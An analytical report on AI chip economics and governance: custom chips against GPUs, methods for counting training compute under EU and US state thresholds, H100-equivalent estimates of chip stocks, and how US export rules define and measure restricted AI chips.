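Custom chips are no longer much faster than GPUs. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs achieve about 90% of their peak speed on transformers and GPUs 70% to 80%. At those rates and the peak speeds above, Ironwood would be only 4% to 19% faster than a Blackwell GPU, whereas the first TPU was on average more than ten times as fast as the GPU of its day. Even this small lead is uncertain, because the estimated utilisation is far above the 52% that Google reported in its own PyTorch test.

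Price matters more. Google claims that an Ironwood chip costs it 44% less than a GB200 server over its lifetime. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by The Straits Times, says TPUs cost outside customers about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and offer competitive performance. Much of that saving would disappear if Nvidia cut its prices.

The largest programmes have probably reached their break-even volumes. By October 2025 Anthropic was using about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at one site in Indiana, more than the 437,500 needed to break even in the earlier example of a custom chip that arrived two years late. Design may also be getting cheaper. Google's engineers use its Gemini models to find bugs in new chips, and Amazon says AI agents helped make an important training circuit in Trainium4 30% more energy-efficient.

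Nvidia's pace remains a serious threat. Amazon first expected Trainium4 in late 2026 or early 2027 and now expects it in the second half of 2027, though with higher performance targets. Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* calculates that Trainium4 will have 50% to 71% of the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which Amazon is already installing. This estimate is rough, because Head Topics is a news aggregator and Amazon's figures are only targets, but it suggests that Trainium4 will have to compete on price, as Trainium3 does. Amazon's cloud chief says the company already has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

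In most of the older successes, the organisation that paid for a chip was also its main user. Google and Amazon are moving away from that pattern by selling to others. Their own needs still guarantee a large minimum demand, which Graphcore never had. But Trainium depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both developing their own chips. If either moved its work to those chips, Amazon would lose one of its largest customers.

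Nearly every maker can currently sell all the chips it can get, which makes 2026 a poor test of what buyers prefer. Demand for Nvidia's GPUs exceeds supply, and Google says that customers have already contracted for every TPU it has available. Some TPU customers may have chosen them because they could not get enough GPUs. Buyers' preferences would be clearer in a slump, when they would have more choice. The Straits Times cites a forecast that opposition to data centres could cut technology companies' expected 2027 spending of $1.4 trillion by 5% to 7%, or $70 billion to $98 billion. That cut would probably be too small to end the shortage.

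### The risk that models change

A custom chip can also fail because AI developers start building a different kind of model. The most extreme change would be to models that do not depend on matrix multiplication. TPUs and Trainium would then lose most of their value. GPUs could still run the new models, but much more slowly, because most of their speed now comes from matrix units.

Smaller changes are more likely, and some have already caused problems. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Microsoft designed its first Maia chip more for image processing than for generative AI, and that the chip never ran the company's AI services at scale. The second version arrived about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes that made the chip unstable in simulation. Both chips multiply matrices, so a chip can be unsuitable or late even when the basic arithmetic stays the same.

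Google has had to adjust quickly too. It announced an inference chip with memory sized for reasoning models 19 months after OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. Seven months later, Google announced the 8i Max, with twice the memory bandwidth, to handle longer inputs. But Amazon says a new compression method in Trainium4 shrinks the KV cache by about 70%. If such methods spread, chips with a lot of on-chip memory would have less of an advantage.

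Companies that design both chips and models can reduce this risk. Google planned its eighth generation of chips with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so the chip designers knew early what the next models would need. Amazon's Ergo has a very conservative design, according to Xie and colleagues, with none of the main architectural ideas published since January 2025. A company can keep its own models suited to its chips in this way, but it cannot control its customers' models. Selling to outsiders therefore increases revenue but exposes the chip to more kinds of change.

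Becoming outdated is worse for a chip that can only train models than for one that runs them. An inference chip that does not suit the newest models can still run older ones for as long as people use them. Developers seldom train old designs again, so an outdated training chip would have little use unless it could also run inference, as Google's can.

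## Counting compute across different chips

Regulators can measure compute as the total used in a training run, in FLOP, or as the speed of a stock of hardware, in FLOP per second. If everyone used the same chip, counting chips would give a fair idea of both. But with TPUs, Trainiums and several generations of GPU in use, equal numbers of chips can provide very different amounts of compute.

### The thresholds in law

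The EU and three US states use the total for a training run to decide which AI models bring extra duties for their developers.

| Where | Threshold, in operations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²³ | Suggests a general-purpose model, if it can also generate content such as text or images |
| EU | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ | Makes it a "frontier model" |

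In the EU, a developer has to notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The lower threshold is only an indication. The Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

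Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws share the same threshold. California's law already applies, and the other two start to take effect in January 2027. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that Illinois counts "integer or floating-point operations" and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Including integer operations could matter for custom chips because some, like the first TPU, are fastest at integer arithmetic.

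These thresholds work only if developers agree on what to count. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells them to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train this one. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will follow them when it enforces the law.

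### Counting from the model

For an ordinary large language model, the simplest estimate multiplies the number of parameters *P* by the number of training tokens *D*:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for two operations in total. Training then works backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

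Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the US threshold.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another of its examples, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, took only 7.5 × 10²². Only the smaller model is therefore above the general-purpose threshold.

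Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU threshold.

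For long texts, the formula errs in the other direction and undercounts compute, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. The Commission says this work is negligible if the model's parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, which is true of practically every language model. But the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, applies this condition to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), not its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. By that paper's arithmetic, the comparisons add about 4% to its compute for texts of 8,000 tokens, but about two-thirds for texts of 128,000. A developer that does much of its training on very long texts and uses only the short formula could report far too little compute.

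### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts with the chips. The European Commission gives the formula as:

C = N × L × H × U

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed and *U* is utilisation. A data sheet gives the peak speed, which assumes a perfectly balanced workload. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the share of peak speed a real run achieves depends on communication between chips, how well the work divides into parallel parts and the software.

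In 8-bit format, an H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation it does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴, so one chip would take about 146,000 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Google's TPUv7 (Ironwood) has a peak of 4.614 × 10¹⁵ and would take about 63,000 days at the same utilisation. A cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore reach the threshold in about 15 days with H100s and in just over six with TPUs.

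Suppose an inspector knows only that a developer used 146,000 chip-days. The inspector assumes H100s, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, and estimates a total of 10²⁵ operations. The table shows the true total if some of those assumptions were wrong.

| What the developer really used | True total | The inspector's estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 times too high |
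| H100s at 20% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 times too high |
| Trainium2 chips, with about two-thirds of the peak speed | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 times too high |
| H100s at 52% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 23% too low |
| TPUv7 chips | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 57% too low |
| TPUv7 chips at 52% utilisation | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 67% too low |

The errors multiply, as the last row shows. Another source of error is that data sheets for some chips list a second, "sparse" peak. It is twice the ordinary "dense" peak, but a chip can reach it only if half the numbers in each small group of parameters are zero.

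A reasonable guess about utilisation can put a compute estimate far off, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s, and that it did most of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits. An outsider who assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that the model-based formula gives. The two methods agree only if utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is the same as 35% of the 16-bit peak. A utilisation figure is therefore useless unless the developer also states which peak it refers to.

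The model-based method avoids all these errors because parameters and tokens do not depend on the chip. A developer who moves a run from GPUs to TPUs, or from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, changes how long it takes but not how many multiplications the model requires. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the change of format does not affect the legal total either. (US export rules on chips, by contrast, give more weight to operations on longer numbers.)

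The hardware method can give the wrong total even when the developer has exact information about its chips. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work from the count. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a developer who counts everything the chips did will report a third too much.

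The Commission allows a developer that trains on several kinds of chip to use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. If utilisation also differs, with 6,000 H100s running at 35% and 4,000 TPUv7s at 50%, multiplying average peak speed by average utilisation gives a total about 7% too low, because the TPUs' share of the computation is larger than their share of the chips. A developer can avoid this error by calculating the compute for each kind of chip separately and adding the results.

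The guidelines allow an error of 7%, since they let a developer use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. But guessing 40% utilisation when the true figure is 52% produces an error of the full 30%. With that margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

For mixed hardware, then, the model-based count is the better one for developers to report. Regulators still need the hardware-based count as a check, because outsiders can sometimes observe a data centre's size and power use but not how many tokens a model was trained on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses the limits of both methods, including the difficulty of complex model designs, and the need for standard methods. Chips that securely record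 their own use could eventually make the hardware-based count more reliable.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up a stock of different chips, an analyst has to convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while a million Trainium2s count as about 660,000.

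Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and people find a number of chips easier to picture than a number of operations. It chose 8-bit operations because they are now common in inference and, as far as it knows, in training at the major laboratories. On most chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the ranking would be much the same in 16 bits. The choice matters when a chip doesn't follow this pattern. If two chips are equally fast in 8 bits, but only the first doubles its speed with 4-bit numbers and the other gains nothing, the first would count as two of the second in a 4-bit measure.

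H100-equivalents don't measure memory, the links between chips or software quality. Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, counts as about 80% of its training chip, the TPU 8t, when the two are compared by peak 8-bit speed. Yet the 8i reads its memory about a third faster and would probably generate text faster too. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can also differ greatly in how much training they can do if only one has fast links and well-tuned software.

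In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Counting only H100-equivalents would therefore miss more than half of the growth in inference capacity. Peak operations remain a more sensible measure for training, which does much more arithmetic for each number it reads.

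### Estimating what companies do not disclose

The conversion into H100-equivalents is exact arithmetic, but the number of chips is often a guess. Epoch AI's estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which sells its chips and reports the revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. It can check the results against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million GPUs of the H100's generation and six million of the next, not counting sales to China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each newer package separately, so the second figure is equivalent to three million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low respectively.

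Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking equipment in its 2025 financial year. Its managers said that custom chips made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. To convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU model by adding Broadcom's estimated profit margin to the likely cost of the silicon, memory and packaging.

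The largest remaining uncertainty is which chip models Google bought, since Epoch AI relies mainly on conversations with experts and analysts for this. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent it all on one chip model, using Epoch AI's median prices and Google's published 8-bit speeds.

| Model | Price to Google | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
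| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

The same spending could thus buy between one and three million chips. The true mix is somewhere in between, but a small error in it can noticeably change the estimate. Counting chips can also understate growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were faster.

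Epoch AI is least confident about Trainium. Amazon designs these chips itself and mostly rents them out, so there are no sales to outsiders to count, and few analysts follow them. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It used satellite data and company statements to estimate that two large sites held about a million chips, then guessed what share of the total that was. A month later, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. "Landed" could mean that the chips were working or only that they had arrived.

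One sentence from Amazon improved the estimate more than months of satellite data had. Governments could cheaply remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every large chip designer to report its shipments by model, though they would still need a way to check the reports.

### Chips owned, running and used

Even an accurate count of shipments would not show how much compute a developer could use for training, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It puts the number running by then at about 16 million if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

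The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that. A register of owners would therefore also need to record who has the right to use each chip. Epoch AI has so far assigned all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon, but it plans to revise this for TPUs now that Google's customers are buying them outright. It also doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

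Analysts can also estimate a developer's compute from its power capacity, but that estimate too depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that all the chips were H100s, each needing 1,400 watts (700 for the chip and 700 for cooling and other equipment), would get fewer than 1.4 million. The estimates differ because newer chips do more operations per watt.

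### Whether inference chips add to training capacity

Chips that can run models but not adjust their parameters can still contribute to training, because developers now use inference as part of it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating synthetic data also takes inference. Leaving these chips out of an estimate could therefore understate how much training their owner could do.

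Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on everything the model writes, generation therefore makes up a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps only a tenth, as in the Commission's example, the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, and generation makes up 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

Generation takes an even larger share of the chips' time, because the chips often wait for memory while generating. If utilisation is 40% in training and 10% in generation (both illustrative), generation takes 57% of the time when the developer trains on every generated token, and 93% when it trains on a tenth of them. Moving all generation to inference chips would let the developer do 2.3 times as much of this training on the same training chips in the first case, and 14 times as much in the second.

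Regulators should therefore count inference chips, but in a separate total. An owner with only inference chips could not train a model from scratch, and the chips would add little to a run that consists mostly of learning from existing text. Adding them to the total for training chips would overstate what the owner could do in such a run. Leaving them out would understate what the owner could do with reinforcement learning, and that error will grow if developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

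However, sorting chips into the two totals by product label would not work. Epoch AI lists the fourth-generation TPU among Google's inference-optimised chips, but Apple trained its 2024 server model on that TPU. The separate total makes sense only for chips that technically cannot train models, or that train them too slowly to be useful.

### Are compute thresholds any use?

Measuring compute accurately helps a regulator only if compute indicates which models are dangerous. Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that compute thresholds are short-sighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She holds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can make a trained model much more capable with little or no extra training compute, for example by giving it tools or letting it work longer on an answer.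 She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on over four times as many tokens, so by the formula above Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A compute threshold set between the two would still have covered Falcon but not the stronger Llama model.

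The best answer to Hooker is in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations as a Regulatory Tool* (2024) by Heim and Koessler, published two months before her essay. They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and should not by itself determine what a developer must do about it, but they defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Compute tends to rise with capability, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Testing for dangerous capabilities measures risk more directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and testing every small model would waste effort.

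The two sides therefore disagree less about compute than about how often a filter can be allowed to miss a dangerous model. False alarms do little harm if a developer can contest them, as it can in the EU, but missed models are more serious. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024, yet its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Better algorithms make such cases more likely. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later.

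Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, creates another gap. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability, but the European Commission does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. For the lower EU threshold, Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

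Lawmakers have mostly sided with Heim and Koessler, while accepting part of Hooker's criticism. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so it can cover a capable model below the threshold. Illinois combined compute with revenue, though a revenue test exempts small developers regardless of how dangerous their models are. The Trump administration moved furthest from a fixed compute threshold. Mondaq reports that its recent order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models contains no such threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

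A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips improve. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, while the same number of TPUv7s would take about six. Mondaq cites a forecast that the number of models above that threshold will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators will then have to examine many more models or raise the threshold, which would exempt models as capable as those they now consider worth examining.

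## How chip rules define what they cover

Nearly everyone uses computer chips, but only a few organisations buy the chips used to train leading AI models. As long as the two kinds of hardware stay separate, a government can restrict AI chips without restricting ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI and all non-AI computing from their rules, and regularly reconsider which chips they control.

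Specialisation should make it easier to restrict AI chips without affecting other users. A limit on GPUs could take away the chips a weather centre runs its forecasts on, while a limit on TPUs would barely affect the centre because it has little use for them.

### Could ordinary hardware train a leading model?

The argument fails if hardware that anyone can buy is good enough for training. In 2019, researchers at Rice University reported that their program SLIDE trained a neural network on a 44-core CPU 3.5 times as fast as on Nvidia's V100 GPU. In many networks, only a few units respond strongly to any one input, so most of the multiplications contribute almost nothing. SLIDE used hashing to pick out the units likely to respond strongly, and calculated only those. A later version, written with help from Intel, was up to seven times as fast as the GPU.

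If SLIDE worked as well for language models, governments would have to control server CPUs, which have a much larger second-hand market than AI chips. But the test suited SLIDE unusually well. The network chose among 670,000 product labels, so most of its computation was in a huge final layer where few units mattered for each input. The researchers' company later trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on CPUs, but that model is about 1/250 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. GPUs have also improved, and an H100's peak 16-bit speed is about eight times that of a V100. Developers now save a similar amount of computation with mixture-of-experts models, which skip whole blocks of parameters and so still suit chips with matrix units.

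Gaming GPUs are a more serious challenge than CPUs. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, about 4,400 of these cards would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 100 days. They would probably not reach 40%, because each card has only 24 GB of memory and exchanges data at about 64 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s between H100s. At 10% utilisation, the run would take about 17,500 cards, which a determined company could conceivably assemble. But leading developers now use much larger clusters. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes some that have outgrown single data centres.

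China provides the best practical test, because companies there have the strongest reason to make do with ordinary hardware. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The laboratories could get these chips only by renting them abroad or smuggling them. The analysis relies on traces in the models and is not proof, but companies would be unlikely to go to that trouble if gaming cards worked nearly as well.

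The separation therefore holds for the largest training runs. It is weaker for smaller ones, and weakest for inference, since a good gaming PC can run a small model.

### How US export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the most detailed definition of an AI chip. Its rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind TSMC.

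In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers used in those operations. The second was a rate of 600 GB/s or more for exchanging data with other chips, included because large training runs depend on fast links. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

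A year later, BIS dropped the link test in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept the limit on processing, under the name Total Processing Performance (TPP), and added a measure called performance density:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Performance density = TPP/area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

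Only dense operations count towards TPP, and a chip that supports several number formats is rated on the one that gives the highest TPP. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, which gives the same TPP. Google's TPUv7 does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,900. The same formula applies to GPUs and custom chips, and a designer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting a different format.

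The density limit closes a gap in the TPP limit. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If a designer split an H100, which has 814 square millimetres of silicon, into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4.

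| TPP | Performance density | Treatment in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full restriction |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full restriction |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification first |

The last two rows cover what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone", in which a seller has to notify the government before exporting and may still face a restriction. A designer could still avoid every row by splitting the H100 into ten chips instead of four, each with a TPP of about 1,580. Few buyers would want this, because they would need ten times as many chips and much more wiring.

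The two full restrictions still had the same limits in January 2025 (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025). BIS based its November 2026 rule on the same category of chip.

To protect ordinary computing, the 2023 rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia designed a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. The chips BIS targeted in 2022 barely exceeded the limit, but within three years the best gaming cards were well above it. A fixed TPP limit therefore becomes worse at separating AI chips from ordinary ones over time, unless the government raises it or exempts gaming cards.

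### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

Nvidia responded to each definition with chips for the Chinese market that fell just outside it.

| Chip | TPP | Speed of links, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |

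Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links between chips but kept the arithmetic speed that most AI work uses. Both were legal to sell in China until the 2023 rule, which applied regardless of link speed. By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, setting aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. This slowed training somewhat, but V3 was still one of the best open models of its time, so the limit on link speed was a weak obstacle.

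For the H20, Nvidia did the reverse, keeping the fast links and improving the memory but disabling most of the arithmetic capacity. Nvidia evidently designed the chip around the rule's limits. Its TPP of 2,370 is just below the 2,400 at which notification starts, and its density of about 2.9 is just below the other limit of 3.2.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, because of the speed of its memory and interconnect. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The government relented that summer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau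 to half of what it ships to users in the United States.

With precise limits, a company knows exactly what it may sell and how to design the best permitted chip. BIS could discourage such designs by keeping the definition vague, but then honest sellers could not tell which products were legal. Companies that design chips for their own data centres have less reason to tailor them to the limits, because they don't need a version for China. That will change if Google and Amazon sell more of their chips abroad.

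### Why one number fits inference badly

The H20 also shows that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 GB. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read all of them from memory. An H100 can do that 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 is about a fifth faster with 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20's arithmetic units could handle more than 2,000 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time.

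The H100 overtakes the H20 once a chip serves about 44 users in one batch, if we ignore the memory that each user's text takes up. In training, which also works in large batches, the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast. TPP is therefore a fair measure of a chip's performance in training and large-batch inference, but a poor measure of how quickly it can write long answers for a few users.

The same problem affects limits on whole data centres. In November 2026, BIS set a limit of 12 million TPP on the computing power that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The table shows how many chips of each kind this limit allows and their total memory bandwidth.

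| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth, million GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | 36,900 | 325 | 2.4 |
| TPU 8t (training) | 50,400 | about 240 | 1.6 |
| TPU 8i (inference) | 40,400 | about 300 | 2.6 |
| H20 | 2,370 | about 5,070 | 20.3 |

Under the same limit, a data centre with Google's inference chips could read memory about 60% faster than one with Google's training chips. The H20 row is hypothetical because that chip falls below the definition and would not count towards the limit.

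Epoch AI's inference index gives a similar result. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, though its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. The index is uncertain, because the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it on a real model.

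BIS has partly accepted the point about memory. Its January 2026 policy for China applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the usual kind of separate memory and includes high-bandwidth memory.) The H200 meets both conditions, and the TPUv7 meets neither. But a limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't constrain chips that use no DRAM. Groq's first inference chip reads its on-chip memory at about 80,000 GB/s, none of which would count towards the limit. A regulator that cares about inference would do better to measure the bandwidth of all the memory a chip reads from, whether on-chip or separate.

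### Where rules can attach as designers multiply

When Nvidia designed nearly every important AI chip, a government could learn most of what it needed from one company. Now it would have to deal with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and several start-ups. Other stages of production still involve fewer companies.

| Stage | Main companies outside China | What a rule at this stage could miss |
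|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and many others | New designers and front companies |
| Design services for custom chips | Broadcom and Marvell | Companies that finish their own designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Chips that use only on-chip memory |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Chips from Chinese factories |

Broadcom and Marvell know a custom chip's specifications long before production, so they would be useful sources of information. They are less useful for enforcement, since Nvidia does not need them and Google already uses MediaTek too. Memory makers supply the memory for both GPUs and most custom chips. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this as an attempt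 to prevent loopholes.

TSMC is the most promising place to apply a rule, because it makes almost every leading chip designed outside China. But a manufacturer can be deceived about its customer. In late 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until it can show otherwise. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to do this, which depend on whether the government has approved the designer, whether the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" one, or whether an approved company packages the chip. A packager could, for example, confirm that a chip had fewer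 than 30 billion transistors, well below the H100's 80 billion. This test is cruder than total processing performance (TPP), but a packager can apply it without knowing how the chip performs.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed these routes according to where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The change has affected companies that were probably not its targets. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that designers based in Israel cannot count as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

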